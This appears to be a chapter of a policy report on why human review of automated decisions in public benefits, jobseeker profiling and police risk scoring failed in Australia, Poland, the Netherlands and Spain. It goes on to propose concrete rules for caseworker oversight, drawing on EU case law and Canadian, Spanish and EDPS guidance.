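Overseers in public programmes work under managers, savings targets and legal rules that experiments mostly leave out. Inquiries and audits of four systems, in Australia, Poland, the Netherlands and Spain, show how these conditions can make human review fail. Only the Dutch system was AI in the usual sense, a model that learned from data. In Australia and the Netherlands, the worst fault was in the policy, so a caseworker who followed instructions carefully would have reached the same wrong result as the computer.

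### Robodebt in Australia

Robodebt was an Australian government scheme, begun in 2015, to recover benefits from people who had supposedly under-declared their earnings. A royal commission, a powerful form of public inquiry, reported on it in July 2023. According to the report's overview chapter, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), the Department of Human Services compared the income people had declared each fortnight with the yearly income their employers had reported to the tax office. If the two did not match and the person could not explain why, the system divided the employer's figure evenly over the fortnights in the period. Where this average was too high for the benefit paid, the system recorded a debt.

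Suppose a student earned A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost the job and claimed benefits for the other half. If the employer gave the whole year as the period of employment, the system would average her A$13,000 over 26 fortnights and treat her as having earned A$500 in each, including those for which she had truthfully declared no income.

Robodebt used arithmetic and involved no AI. iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body* quotes the commission's description of "a system of business rules" that could not depart from its defined actions.

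Before Robodebt, data-matching found about 300,000 discrepancies a year, and compliance officers investigated the 20,000 or so with the highest risk, according to *Centrelink’s automated debt raising and recovery system* (Glenn, 2017), the acting Commonwealth Ombudsman's report on the scheme. Officers read the file, contacted the person and, if necessary, required the employer to supply details. Robodebt handed this work to the person who had received the benefit. The department planned about 783,000 interventions for 2016–17, nearly forty times as many as before. From September 2016 it sent 20,000 notifications a week, about as many as the cases it had previously investigated in a year.

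The expected savings depended on keeping staff out of the process. The department left the compliance team's telephone number off its letters so that people would have to respond online, and it told compliance officers to direct them online.

According to the royal commission, the online phase of Robodebt aimed to reduce human involvement and preferably remove it. Most debts from this phase had no human reviewer. This does not match some later accounts, which describe Robodebt as a failure by staff to do their checks. The EDPS, for example, writes that employees were formally responsible for validating the debt notices but processed many without proper review because managers cared more about volume than accuracy.

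The EDPS's description better fits an interim stage that began in July 2015, when staff worked through 100,000 discrepancies by hand. People who responded at least spoke to an officer who could listen and use judgement. But the officers were applying the method that the software would later automate, and they too relied on the tax office's figures when somebody did not respond, so more diligent officers would have produced the same unlawful debts.

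Staff who noticed errors had little power to correct them. In January 2017 a long-serving employee told a journalist that officers were not allowed to check the automated results against evidence that the person or employer had provided. An official statement dismissed her claims as incorrect, according to Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*. The department nevertheless introduced a manual check, which the commission took as tacit confirmation that some of the staff's concerns were valid. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer in Queensland, warned that the government was "stealing" from vulnerable people, and retired in mid-2017 after nobody acted on her warnings, The Canberra Times reports. A later inquiry into officials' conduct found that the department's culture discouraged critical discussion and that people often saw criticism as delaying government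 policy, according to SBS.

By 27 January 2017, 99,404 people had debts based on averaging, or 76% of those who had been through the online system. One woman in Glenn's investigation, "Ms C", was told she owed A$4,386.09. She asked for a reassessment in early November 2016 and sent in payslips, but in December a debt collector demanded immediate payment. In January an officer reassessed the case by hand and reduced the debt to A$507.55. By then she had lost her job, which she attributed to the stress, and had told a minister that she was having suicidal thoughts. The royal commission knew of people who had died by suicide after the scheme raised debts against them.

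The government eventually refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people and cancelled debts of A$1.751 billion. In June 2026 the Federal Court approved a further A$475 million in compensation, which about 125,000 registered claimants will share. The New Daily (2026) puts the cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion. Ministers had expected the package of measures that included Robodebt to save A$1.7 billion.

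### Why it took until 2019 to stop

In 2014, before the scheme began, lawyers at the department responsible for benefits policy warned that averaging might not be consistent with Australian law, which bases benefits on what a person actually earned in each fortnight. The proposal that went to the cabinet did not mention averaging.

By the end of 2016 newspapers were carrying many reports of wrong debts, and several outside bodies then reviewed the scheme. The government's digital agency got four days for a review that should have taken four weeks, according to The Mandarin's *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report*. Glenn concluded in April 2017 that the debts were accurate "based on the information which is available" to the department, and for the next two years ministers cited this as proof that the scheme was lawful. Officials had misled his office about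 the 2014 advice. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that one senior official engaged in serious corrupt conduct by intentionally misleading the Ombudsman, and another by misleading colleagues while they prepared the cabinet proposal. It found no corrupt conduct by the four other people it investigated.

The most instructive failure was at the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, where people could contest a debt. Its members were independent, had the evidence, and could set a debt aside. In a number of cases they did, because an average cannot prove what somebody earned in a particular fortnight. The department complied with those decisions without appealing but went on averaging other people's income, so review helped only those who had the confidence to appeal. The tribunal did not publish its first-level decisions, so few people outside could see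 the pattern.

Two court cases in 2019 finally forced the government to consult the Solicitor-General, its most senior legal adviser, who confirmed that averaged income alone could not establish a debt. That November, the government announced that it would stop raising debts on that basis.

Australia has since had a smaller case of the same kind. In 2025, the Ombudsman found that a system enforcing jobseekers' obligations had unlawfully cancelled 964 people's payments between April 2022 and July 2024. An IT error caused the automatic cancellations, according to *Ombudsman releases scathing report on ‘Robodebt 2.0’* (2025), an article in the left-wing newspaper Green Left.

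### Jobseekers' profiles in Poland

From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used a scoring tool to decide how much help each unemployed person could get. An advisor asked each jobseeker a fixed set of questions and entered the answers. One question, about the main obstacle to finding work, had 22 possible answers. The total score placed the person in one of three profiles. According to HIIG, a Berlin institute that studies the internet and society, 2% of people were placed in the first profile, 65% in the second and 33% in the third, which was for those the tool judged hardest to place. This too was a fixed scoring rule, but *What Makes an Ideal Unemployed Person?*, a study of the tool, argues that its technical appearance concealed value judgements about the unemployed.

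The advisors were also the overseers and could change a profile. They did so in 0.58% of cases, according to labour ministry figures published in 2015 by the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group.

According to the EDPS, advisors were held back by having too many clients, too little training, and no clear guidelines on when or how to override the tool. The form in which the results appeared also made it hard to judge whether a profile suited the person. Some local managers discouraged or prohibited changes because they feared scrutiny from higher authorities, a risk that advisors did not run when they accepted a bad profile.

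*Changing social citizenship through information technology*, by Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, finds that the profiling tool excluded large numbers of unemployed people from training and other employment programmes and left them no right of appeal. A jobseeker in the wrong profile therefore depended entirely on the advisor to correct it, and advisors almost never changed a profile.

The scoring rules became public only because Panoptykon went to court to obtain them. In 2018 Poland's Constitutional Tribunal ruled that only an act of parliament, not a ministry regulation, could determine what data the tool would use. The government abolished profiling the following year. An advisor with time and permission could have moved a misplaced jobseeker into a better profile, though this would not have fixed the missing legal basis.

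### Childcare benefits in the Netherlands

The Dutch tax administration pays parents an advance towards childcare costs and can later reclaim it. From 2013 it used a self-learning model to score applications for the risk of error or fraud, and sent the highest-scoring ones to officials for manual review. For a time, one of the model's indicators was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality.

Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) found that the officials received no information about why an application had scored highly. They could not tell whether the score reflected a missing contract or a foreign passport. They knew only that there was some reason to suspect the family, which made it harder to check the application impartially.

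The consequences were much worse if they found a discrepancy. Under the administration's "all or nothing" policy, parents who could not prove that they had paid their full share of the childcare costs had to repay the whole allowance. A mother who had received €12,000 and could not document €300 of her own contribution might have to repay all of it. The Council of State, the highest court for such disputes, upheld this reading of the law until October 2019, when it ruled that the administration could demand a proportionate amount. Before then, an official who thought a demand absurdly harsh would have had to go against the policy, the managers and the courts.

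The model was also only one of the reasons families came under suspicion. Many were suspected because investigators had targeted their childcare agency and stopped payments to all of its customers, and better review of the model's scores would not have helped them.

The authorities have since recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims, many of whom had faced demands for tens of thousands of euros. The affair came to light through a lawyer for some of the parents, a critical report by the National Ombudsman in 2017, and the persistence of two members of parliament and of journalists at *Trouw* and RTL Nieuws. In its December 2020 report, *Unprecedented Injustice*, a parliamentary committee concluded that the state had violated basic principles of the rule of law. The government resigned a month later. In 2021 the Dutch data protection authority fined the tax administration €2.75 million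 for unlawful and discriminatory use of nationality data.

### VioGén in Spain

In the first three cases, the state wrongly took or withheld something, whereas VioGén, a system Spain's interior ministry has run since 2007, can fail by leaving a person unprotected. When a woman reports violence by a partner or former partner, a police officer fills in a questionnaire about the incident, the man and her circumstances. A formula weights the answers and gives a risk level from negligible to extreme, which determines how much protection the police provide. The formula comes from conventional statistics, so whether it counts as AI depends partly on the definition used.

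Officers are supposed to raise the level if it seems too low, but they may not lower it. In 2022 the Eticas Foundation, which audits algorithms, reported that officers left it unchanged in 95% of cases. The ministry did not give Eticas access to the system's data, and the audit relied on public documents and on interviews with women and lawyers. It therefore gives better evidence of how women experienced the assessment than of what officers were thinking. Many of the women criticised the questionnaire, which they had to answer while frightened or in shock. If an answer was wrong, the officer would see a level that matched the form and have no obvious reason to change it.

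In 2024 the *New York Times* reported on a judicial review of the killings of 98 women by partners or former partners. VioGén had rated 55 of the women at negligible or low risk. Most women in the database have low ratings and very few of them are killed, so these figures do not give the system's error rate, but they do show that a low rating is no reason to stop asking questions. Individual deaths brought the problem to public attention, and in 2020 a Spanish court held the state liable in the case of a woman whom the police had rated at negligible risk.

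### What stopped the reviewers

| Obstacle | Where it appeared |
|---|---|
| No criteria for overriding | Polish advisors had no clear guidelines on when to change a profile |
| Too little time | Polish advisors had excessive workloads |
| Managers who discouraged overrides | Some Polish managers prohibited them, and an Australian employee said officers could not check results against evidence on file |
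| Little information beyond the score | Dutch officials did not know why the model had flagged a family |
| Burden of proof on the citizen | Australians had to find old payslips, and Dutch parents had to document every payment |

Poland has the longest list of obstacles, and they reinforced one another. Managers who forbid overrides have no reason to write criteria for them, and without criteria, advisors cannot defend an override to their managers. Giving advisors more time would probably have changed little on its own.

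Placing the burden of proof on claimants did the most damage, because the department treated a failure to reply as evidence of a debt. In the Australian pilots of 2015, only about 40% of people contacted the department. It could therefore expect to average the income of the other 60%, including people who had moved house and never received the letter. Some of the debts went back five years, although the department's website had told people to keep payslips for six months. A reviewer who opens such a file finds no objection from the claimant and nothing to check the figure against. Under the old procedure, officers could avoid this problem by asking the employer.

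The programmes differ in whether a fully attentive caseworker who obeyed every instruction would have reached the right result. In Spain, such a caseworker often would have, because officers had met the woman and could raise the risk level. In Poland, it depended on the local manager. The rules prevented the right result under Robodebt, and also in the Netherlands for any family caught by the all-or-nothing policy. Requiring a second official to sign those decisions would have spread the blame without correcting them.

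Caseworkers can report an unlawful rule. Taylor and other Australian staff did, but the department had no working procedure for acting on their reports. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) therefore recommended processes for managers to review and respond to feedback from frontline staff, and a body with the power to audit automated decisions across government.

### Is 95% agreement automation bias?

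The VioGén figure cannot prove that officers defer to the computer, although people often cite it as proof. Officers may well defer, but faultless caseworkers in the invented benefits agency would also agree with 95% of the recommendations. Caseworkers who overrode 500 of the 10,000 recommendations at random would have the same agreement rate, but they would correct only 25 wrong recommendations, make 475 correct ones wrong, and leave 950 errors in total.

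In VioGén, the officer answers the questionnaire, so the score includes the officer's own judgement and agreeing with it partly means agreeing with oneself. Officers also cannot lower a risk level, so an officer who thinks it is too high appears in the statistics as agreeing.

A very low override rate is more informative, because it limits how many errors the overseers can have caught. Advisors changed 0.58% of the profiles that the Polish tool assigned to jobseekers. If 5% of the profiles were wrong, the advisors corrected only about 12% of the mistakes, even if every change was right. They could have caught every mistake only if the tool was wrong about fewer than six people in a thousand, which is hard to believe of a questionnaire that sorts a whole country's unemployed into three groups.

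Even so, most of those errors may have survived for reasons other than automation bias. An advisor whose manager had banned overrides could see that a profile was wrong and still leave it unchanged. Another could have entered a different answer to get the profile the jobseeker needed, and no override would appear in the records. The override rate does not show how many advisors checked a profile and disagreed with it but did not override it.

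## What must the rules for oversight specify?

Overseers need to know whether they may act on their doubts about an output, and many organisations have not told them. The EDPS gives the example of EPV-R, a score that police and judges in Spain's Basque Country use to estimate the risk of severe violence by a partner. They reportedly often had too little training to interpret the score and were unsure how to take it into account. In some cases they just followed it.

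A vague instruction to review an AI system's output helps little. When the ICO examined automated recruitment tools, most employers regarded them as decision support and employers generally said they required hiring managers to review candidates' scores, but the evidence indicated that in practice the tools were making the decisions alone. The ICO's draft impact assessment (2026) also reports that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

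Vague instructions are also hard to enforce in court. If the only instruction is to "review the score", a manager who glanced at it for ten seconds has complied, and a judge has no standard by which to call the review inadequate. Vague instructions also make it easier to blame the person who signed. The EDPS compares overseers with pilots, whose mistakes are often recorded as "pilot error" even when poor training, flawed procedures or a badly designed cockpit contributed. If a written rule gives caseworkers twelve minutes per claim and their manager allows only six, it is clear that the manager broke the rule.

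### What EU judges required for flagged passengers

Airlines send booking data to a unit in each EU country that looks for signs of terrorism and serious crime. Software compares the data with police databases and with criteria the unit set in advance. An official must review every match, or "hit", before the unit passes it to the police or another authority. In *Ligue des droits humains* (2022), the Court of Justice of the European Union set out what this review must involve.

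Most hits are wrong. EDRi's *Mass surveillance of external travellers may go on, says EU's highest court*, from a network of digital rights groups, reports the European Commission's own figure of five false hits in every six. This makes it much easier for review to reduce errors than in the invented benefits agency, with its 19 correct recommendations for every wrong one. Among hits, the wrong outputs outnumber the correct ones by five to one, so review reduces errors as long as officials are more than one-fifth as likely to drop a false hit as a true one. (A count of errors ignores the possibility that missing one terrorist is far worse than questioning many innocent passengers.)

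The Court held that, besides having an official look at each hit, member states must lay down "clear and precise rules" that guide the officials' analysis and make their practice uniform. The unit must also set objective criteria for checking whether a hit concerns someone who may be involved in terrorism or serious crime, and whether the automated process discriminates. If officials find nothing to support a reasonable suspicion, or have reason to believe the result is discriminatory, the unit must not pass the hit on. The unit must also document the review. The authority that receives the hit must, where applicable, prefer the result of the human review to that of the automated process.

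The passenger must also be able to challenge the outcome. Authorities must ensure that the passenger can understand how the software's criteria and the criteria for human review work, so that they can decide whether to go to court. Authorities need not reveal the criteria themselves at that stage. The court must be able to examine all the grounds and evidence, and so must the passenger unless state security is at risk. According to *A Directive altered beyond recognition*, a commentary on the judgment, this seems to introduce a duty to notify people after a hit.

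The judges also ruled out self-learning software that changes its own criteria without human intervention or review. It might be impossible to find out why such software produced a hit, and the official could not then review the reasons for it.

The judgment interprets a directive on passenger data, so it does not directly bind a benefits agency. A claimant could still argue by analogy, because the Court relied on the rights to privacy, data protection and non-discrimination in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. Even then, the agency would lack full guidance, because the judgment leaves the content of the review criteria to each unit and sets no minimum time for review.

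### What an overseer needs

Sterz and colleagues (2024), whose study the EDPS summarises, start from the overseer instead of the person affected. They name four conditions, each necessary for effective oversight.

| Condition | How the benefits agency could fail it | What a rule can do |
|---|---|---|
| Means to intervene | The screen offers no way to grant a claim against the recommendation | Require the control and name who may use it |
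| Information to understand and evaluate the output | Caseworkers see a score but no payslips | List the documents they must open |
| Agency, or real freedom to override | Overrides count against caseworkers at their appraisal | Forbid penalties |
| Intentions that fit the role | Caseworkers mainly want to clear the queue | State the purpose of review and drop targets that conflict with it |

Every condition is necessary, so more of one cannot make up for a lack of another. In 2020 the British exams regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to standardise school grades, and about 40% of students got lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had an external advisory group, but more expertise would not have helped the group because it had no power to change how the algorithm was applied.

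Rules can give overseers almost all the controls and information they need. They cannot make overseers care about claimants, but they can remove incentives for indifference. The EDPS adds that individual overseers should not bear sole responsibility for meeting the conditions for effective oversight.

In Spain, a guide from the national AI agency, AESIA (2025), turns Article 14 into a "governance model" for providers and deployers. The provider writes governance guides for its system, and the deployer adapts them to its own structure. The model involves managers, technicians, lawyers and auditors. It includes procedures for supervising the system from its design onwards, regular risk assessments, and training that ends with an evaluation. Deployers also document how much autonomy the system has and the oversight procedure for that level of autonomy.

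The guide is not binding, and it identifies the necessary documents better than it explains what they should contain. In its example of a system that proposes amounts of aid for families, an official must validate each amount against the family's economic and social information. The guide sets no minimum time for this check and no standard for rejecting an amount, so a deployer could follow it and still leave officials unsure how to do the check.

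### Which cases need review

Canada's federal government bases its oversight requirements on how much harm a system could do. Each project gets a score, which places it at one of four impact levels. According to the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, the level depends partly on how long a decision's effects last and whether anyone can reverse them. The table shows the main consequences of each level under the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, as it stood before a June 2025 amendment.

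| Level | Likely effects | Human involvement in decisions | Training | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | Little or none, brief and reversible | Not required | None | None |
| II | Moderate, short-term, probably reversible | Not required | Documentation | None |
| III | High, lasting, hard to reverse | Human intervention at specific points, and a human makes the final decision | Documentation and completed courses | Head of the department |
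| IV | Very high, permanent, irreversible | As at level III | Documentation, recurring courses and a way to verify completion | Treasury Board |

A department cannot lower a system's level by adding a reviewer. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* confirms that the directive applies even where an officer makes the final decision. Under a draft amendment, the government's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), people would take part in quality assurance and could override the system at levels I and II, and would review its outputs for "accuracy and appropriateness" at levels III and IV. The government's *Progress on AI in government* reports that the adopted amendment strengthened senior officials' accountability and improved testing and monitoring.

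Impact levels help a government decide which systems need human decisions, but each level covers a whole system. In a benefits system, refusals usually do more harm than grants. Suppose the invented agency's system recommends refusing 3,000 of the 10,000 claims and granting the rest. If 5% of each kind of recommendation are wrong, there are 150 wrong refusals and 350 wrong grants. The agency has 1,000 hours a month for review. If caseworkers read every recommended refusal and a random 1,000 of the recommended grants, they have an average of 15 minutes per claim, instead of the six they would have if they read all 10,000.

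They would then see all 150 wrong refusals but only about 50 of the wrong grants, and the other 300 would take effect. The agency should accept this only if it considers wrong refusals much worse than wrong grants and has legal authority to grant claims automatically. Wrong grants can hurt claimants too, because the agency may later demand the money back. Granting less than the person asked for should count as a refusal.

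AESIA would not accept this arrangement. It recommends that a person validate every output in high-risk uses, even when there are many outputs, and warns that a later check may come after harm that is hard to reverse. An agency that followed this advice and still spent 15 minutes on each claim would need 2,500 hours of review a month.

### What a sample can find

Reviewing a sample is a poor way to correct individual errors. A random tenth of all claims would contain about 50 of the 500 wrong recommendations, so even perfect reviewers would leave about 450 uncorrected. As the EDPS points out, reviewers usually see sampled decisions after they have taken effect, and people outside the sample may have no immediate way to get a remedy.

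A sample is much better at exposing patterns. Suppose 500 of the claimants are self-employed and the system gets 100 of their claims wrong. A 10% sample would contain about 50 of their claims, about ten of them wrong, an error rate of 20%. About 40 of the other 950 sampled claims would be wrong, an error rate of about 4%. An analyst would probably notice the difference.

The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) gives 10% as an example of a sampling rate and recommends a mix of positive and negative outcomes. A flat rate works badly for small groups, since at 10% a group of 60 claimants with a rare disability would contribute only six files. A good rule sets a higher rate for such groups and, as the EDPS recommends, for high-risk cases and low-confidence outputs. The sample should also include some high-confidence outputs, because these can be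 wrong too.

### Before the first harm

"Staff will review decisions regularly" is a bad rule because it lets the agency stop someone's payments in March and review the case in June. Under a better rule, no refusal, reduction or suspension could take effect until a caseworker had reviewed it.

Harm can begin before the formal decision. The EDPS mentions systems that pick out people for arrest and search. An officer may release someone the system picked out wrongly, but only after the arrest. Similarly, if a fraud warning freezes a claimant's payments until a caseworker reviews the file, the claimant may miss a rent payment even if the caseworker clears them. The rule should therefore name the first step that can hurt someone and require review before it.

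Rules that require human review before a decision takes effect must also set a deadline for the review, or claimants could wait indefinitely for money they are owed. LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report for London councils, calls for human review to be timely as well as meaningful and competent.

### Training, evidence and time

A rule that only requires staff to "complete AI training" is too vague. The EDPS recommends training specific to the system, covering what it can and cannot do, how to correct it, and real examples of its failures. The EDPS cites research in which direct exposure to failures during training reduced automation bias. Green found that this bias can persist after training, so oversight should not rely on training alone, but practice on the system's own mistakes is more promising than a general warning.

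The EDPS checklist adds that staff should periodically make decisions without the system, which also guards against the loss of skill that Bainbridge described. An update to the system may make earlier training obsolete, so the rule should specify which updates require a new course. According to the ICO's *Human review*, reviewers should also have enough experience, authority and independence to challenge decisions.

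A rule about evidence should name the documents that the overseer must open. Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* summarises guidance under which reviewers must also consider relevant factors that the algorithm did not use. Telling the overseer to consider the system's explanation is not an adequate substitute. In an experiment described by the EDPS, 220 clinicians chose antidepressant treatments for invented patients, sometimes with a machine learning system's recommendation. They chose less accurately when a wrong recommendation came with a limited but easily understood explanation.

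The checklist recommends hiding sensitive data that the reviewer does not strictly need, such as nationality in most benefit claims. But someone has to know claimants' nationality to find out whether the system treats foreigners worse. The agency can therefore hide nationality from the caseworker who decides a claim and give it to the analyst who compares groups.

How long a review should take depends on the question the reviewer must answer. The EDPS notes that it takes less time to confirm that a photograph shows a person driving than to judge whether it shows an offence. "Sufficient time" is a bad rule because a manager with a backlog will decide what is sufficient. The agency could instead set a minimum by timing experienced caseworkers as they carry out each required step on ordinary files. If they need four minutes to read the documents, three to compare them with the legal conditions,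 three to reach a judgement and two to record it, the minimum is twelve minutes.

Overseers can easily evade a minimum review time by leaving a file open on the screen, so the rules also need a daily limit on claims per overseer. At twelve minutes each, 30 claims take six hours. The checklist also recommends that overseers do no other work during oversight tasks and take breaks after high-stakes or emotionally taxing decisions.

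### Judging before seeing the answer

The EDPS suggests that overseers could record their own decision before they see the system's, if the task is not urgent. The experiments Green cites give some support for this. But the method works only if overseers cannot guess the system's decision. If the agency sends caseworkers only the claims that the system recommends refusing, they know its recommendation before they open each claim.

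If the agency puts the 1,000 randomly chosen grants in the same queue as the 3,000 refusals, without labels, they therefore also keep caseworkers from being sure what the system recommended. Caseworkers will still soon notice that three files in four are refusals. Adding more grants would make the recommendation harder to guess but would leave less time for the refusals.

### When to override

A caseworker could be told to override the system's refusal only if it is clearly wrong, or to refuse only if the documents show that the claimant fails a legal condition. Both instructions give the same result in a clear case, but when the file is unclear, the first leads to a refusal and the second does not. The Court of Justice chose the second approach for passengers by requiring the unit to drop a hit unless its own review supports a reasonable suspicion.

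How sure the caseworker should be that a refusal is wrong before reversing it depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Suppose the agency considers a wrongful refusal three times as bad as a wrongful grant, and a caseworker thinks a recommended refusal has probability p of being wrong. The expected harm is 3p if the caseworker upholds the refusal and 1 − p if the caseworker grants the claim. Granting is therefore better when 3p is greater than 1 − p, or when p is above 25%. A caseworker who reverses a refusal only when it is more likely wrong than right would uphold many refusals that the agency, by its own values, should reverse.

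Nobody can estimate such probabilities precisely for each file, so the rule has to turn the threshold into an instruction. For example, it could require officials to ask for the missing document if they have a specific doubt, and not to refuse the claim while that doubt remains. The law may limit this choice. If a statute requires claimants to prove their income, an internal rule cannot exempt them.

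The rule should also list the usual grounds for an override, such as a wrong fact, missing information, or a sign that the system treats a group unfairly. For questions of judgement, such as whether someone had "good cause" for leaving a job, the EDPS recommends giving overseers criteria for what counts as a good decision. Because no list is complete, caseworkers should be allowed to use any other lawful reason they write down.

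### When two people must agree

In sequential review, a second person sees the first person's decision and confirms or challenges it. In parallel review, both assess the case and neither knows the other's answer. The EDPS thinks sequential review suits administrative settings with time to deliberate, and that parallel review reduces the influence of the first judgement. For refusals of benefits, reducing that influence seems more important, because a tired reviewer who sees that a colleague has signed is likely to sign too.

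The rule "a second person must agree" is still incomplete, because it does not specify what happens when the two people disagree. Suppose two caseworkers independently review all 10,000 recommendations, each with a detection rate of 40% and a false override rate of 3%.

| Who can override | Wrong recommendations corrected | Correct ones wrongly changed | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| One caseworker, no second review | 200 | 285 | 585 |
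| Only both together | 80 | 9 | 429 |
| Either one alone | 320 | 561 | 741 |

If both caseworkers must agree to override the system, the total number of errors falls below the system's original 500, but they correct only 80 of those. If either can override alone, they correct 320 but add far more new errors. Letting either override alone is better only if each correction matters at least 2.3 times as much as each new error. Real caseworkers would make some of the same mistakes as each other, so the differences between the two arrangements would be smaller.

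Reviewing every claim twice takes a lot of staff time. It takes less if a second person reviews only the claims where the caseworker's first judgement differs from the system's recommendation. If caseworkers disagree with the system on 14% of claims, as in the earlier example of unaided first judgements, the second person reviews 560 of the 4,000 claims. The first reviews take 800 hours at twelve minutes each, which leaves 200 hours, or about 20 minutes for each disagreement.

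This arrangement also gives caseworkers less reason to accept a recommendation they doubt just to avoid trouble. Their own judgement is already on record, so accepting the recommendation does not avoid the second review. The second reviewer could also see both answers without knowing which came from the system.

The EDPS checklist includes a documented tie-breaker for disputes between overseers, or between an overseer and a system with high confidence, and escalation to senior management where necessary. The rules must set a deadline and name the person responsible. Otherwise a disputed claim may go unanswered, which for the claimant is much the same as a refusal.

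### Who stops the system, and who restarts it

A caseworker who can only reject individual recommendations cannot stop the same fault from affecting later claimants. The checklist therefore recommends giving overseers "stop-the-line" authority, which lets them pause or halt the whole system when they suspect a systemic problem, without risk of reprisal. AESIA also requires a way to deactivate the system immediately and a continuity plan so that work can go on.

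"Management may suspend the system if necessary" is a weak rule, because the managers who would have to apply it are also responsible for the backlog. A better rule sets a trigger, such as three errors of the same kind in a month, and lets a caseworker suspend the system when it is met. The suspension can be limited to the affected cases, so if the fault concerns self-employed people's income, the system can keep making recommendations about everyone else.

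The rules should cover restarting a system as carefully as stopping it. The power to stop a system achieves little if a manager responsible for meeting processing targets can switch it back on the same afternoon. Someone without such targets should decide whether to restart it, and only after the cause has been explained in writing and the system has passed a test on the claims that went wrong. The agency must also reopen earlier decisions that the fault affected.

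### Reasons, escalation and protection

Many organisations require reasons only when a reviewer rejects an output. This makes accepting it quicker, as in Nevada's plan for unemployment disputes. A good rule requires equal effort for both choices. The caseworker should name the fact and the document that decided the claim, such as "March payslip shows €2,400, limit is €1,900", because a box marked "reviewed" would not help a claimant or a court.

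The record must contain more than a signature if public authorities are to correct problems and explain decisions. AESIA wants the system to record both its proposal and the official's final action. The Canadian draft would have departments document overrides and complaints, use them to find and correct problems, and explain to a person who is refused a benefit how officers used the system's output.

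Staff can take doubts about a claim to a senior caseworker, but they need a different route for doubts about the agency's own policy. Under Robodebt, staff who objected to the method complained to the department that had chosen it. A rule could send such objections to the legal department and require a written answer by a fixed date. This would make it harder for officials to say later that nobody had warned them, though it would not guarantee a lawful policy.

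Finally, the rule should protect people who use the powers it gives them, because fear of the consequences discourages overrides. It should protect a caseworker even when an override later proves wrong, provided that the caseworker acted honestly and recorded a reason. If caseworkers are protected only when they are right, they will still avoid difficult cases. The checklist suggests override frequency as a performance indicator. This may be useful for the agency as a whole, but as a personal target it would push caseworkers to override too often or too rarely.

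### A one-page rule for the benefits agency

The following draft puts these choices together. Its numbers suit the invented agency, and another authority would have to set its own.

**Review of recommendations on benefit claims**

1. *Purpose.* Caseworkers review recommendations to prevent wrongful refusals first and wrongful grants second.
2. *Cases.* They review every recommendation to refuse or reduce a claim, and 1,000 randomly chosen recommendations to grant each month. All arrive in one queue without labels.
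3. *Moment.* No refusal, reduction or suspension takes effect before the review ends. Caseworkers finish each review within ten working days.
4. *Reviewers.* Only caseworkers who have passed the course on this system may review. The course includes claims that the system got wrong. They repeat it every year and after each major update.
5. *Evidence.* Caseworkers open the claim form, the income documents and all letters from the claimant. If a decisive fact is missing or disputed, they ask the claimant or the employer. Silence does not prove the agency's case.
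6. *Time.* Managers allow at least twelve minutes per claim and assign no more than 30 claims a day.
7. *First judgement.* Caseworkers record their own decision, and the fact and document behind it, before they see the recommendation.
8. *Standard.* Caseworkers refuse a claim only if the evidence shows that the claimant fails a legal condition, which they name. The recommendation is not evidence.
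9. *Disagreement.* If the first judgement differs from the recommendation, a second caseworker decides without knowing which answer came from the system. A senior caseworker settles any remaining doubt within three working days.
10. *Record.* The log keeps the recommendation, the first judgement, the final decision and the reasons for every reviewed claim.
11. *Stopping.* A caseworker who finds three errors of the same kind in a month may halt recommendations on such claims. Staff then decide them by hand. Only the head of quality may restart the system, after a written finding and a test. The agency reopens affected decisions.
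12. *Objections to policy.* Caseworkers may send these directly to the legal department, which answers in writing within ten working days.
13. *Protection.* Nobody may penalise a caseworker for an honest override, halt or objection, or set personal targets for overrides.

The first and second reviews fit into the agency's 1,000 hours, but telephone calls, training and manual work during a halt do not, so the agency would need more staff time or fewer sampled grants. The draft also leaves 6,000 recommended grants a month without individual review. Canada's directive would not allow this for a level III system, because it requires a human to make the final decision on those claims too.

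### Do detailed rules crowd out judgement?

One objection to a page like this is that caseworkers will satisfy the rule instead of thinking about the claimant. They can open four documents without reading them, wait for the twelve minutes to pass, and copy the same reason into every file. Bainbridge's operators could also keep their logs without paying attention. A second objection is that a person was involved partly to handle cases that no rule foresaw. If the rule decides everything, the caseworker only applies it more slowly than a computer would.

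The second objection holds for rules that dictate the result. An instruction to refuse every claim with a document missing would stop a caseworker from helping a claimant whose papers burned in a fire. Most of the draft instead gives caseworkers time, evidence and the power to act, and leaves them to decide what the evidence means. Removing the rule about time would not give them more room for judgement, because the manager would then set the pace.

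Some discretion should also have limits. Laux, who co-developed the distinction between constitutive and corrective roles, proposes "institutionalised distrust", which the EDPS summarises. Institutions would assume that overseers can be biased, careless or self-interested, and guard against this with measures such as collective decisions, limited terms and access to the courts. A claimant whose caseworker dislikes foreigners is better off if the caseworker must name a legal condition and a document. Laux accepts that this approach would not remove all risk from AI systems.

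The worry about empty compliance is more serious. The EDPS states that its 39-box checklist is for reflection and improvement, not formal compliance, but a busy organisation could easily treat it as a compliance tool. Paperwork also takes time from the review itself. The State of Oregon's *Human in the Loop Documentation* sets a sensible limit for low-risk internal work. A reviewer checks the facts that would cause harm if wrong, such as names, dates and amounts, and in many cases an existing step, such as signing a document, serves as the record. A signature is not enough when a benefit is refused, but the record can still be part of an existing step if the caseworker's reason goes straight into the decision letter, so that nobody has to write it twice.

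None of the experiments described earlier compared overseers who had a detailed written rule with overseers who did not, so the main evidence for such rules is what went wrong without them. An agency can test each item in its rule on its own staff by placing known errors among the real claims. If caseworkers catch no more errors with twelve minutes than with six, the agency should look at how they use the extra time before adding another rule.

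## How can a public authority organise oversight?

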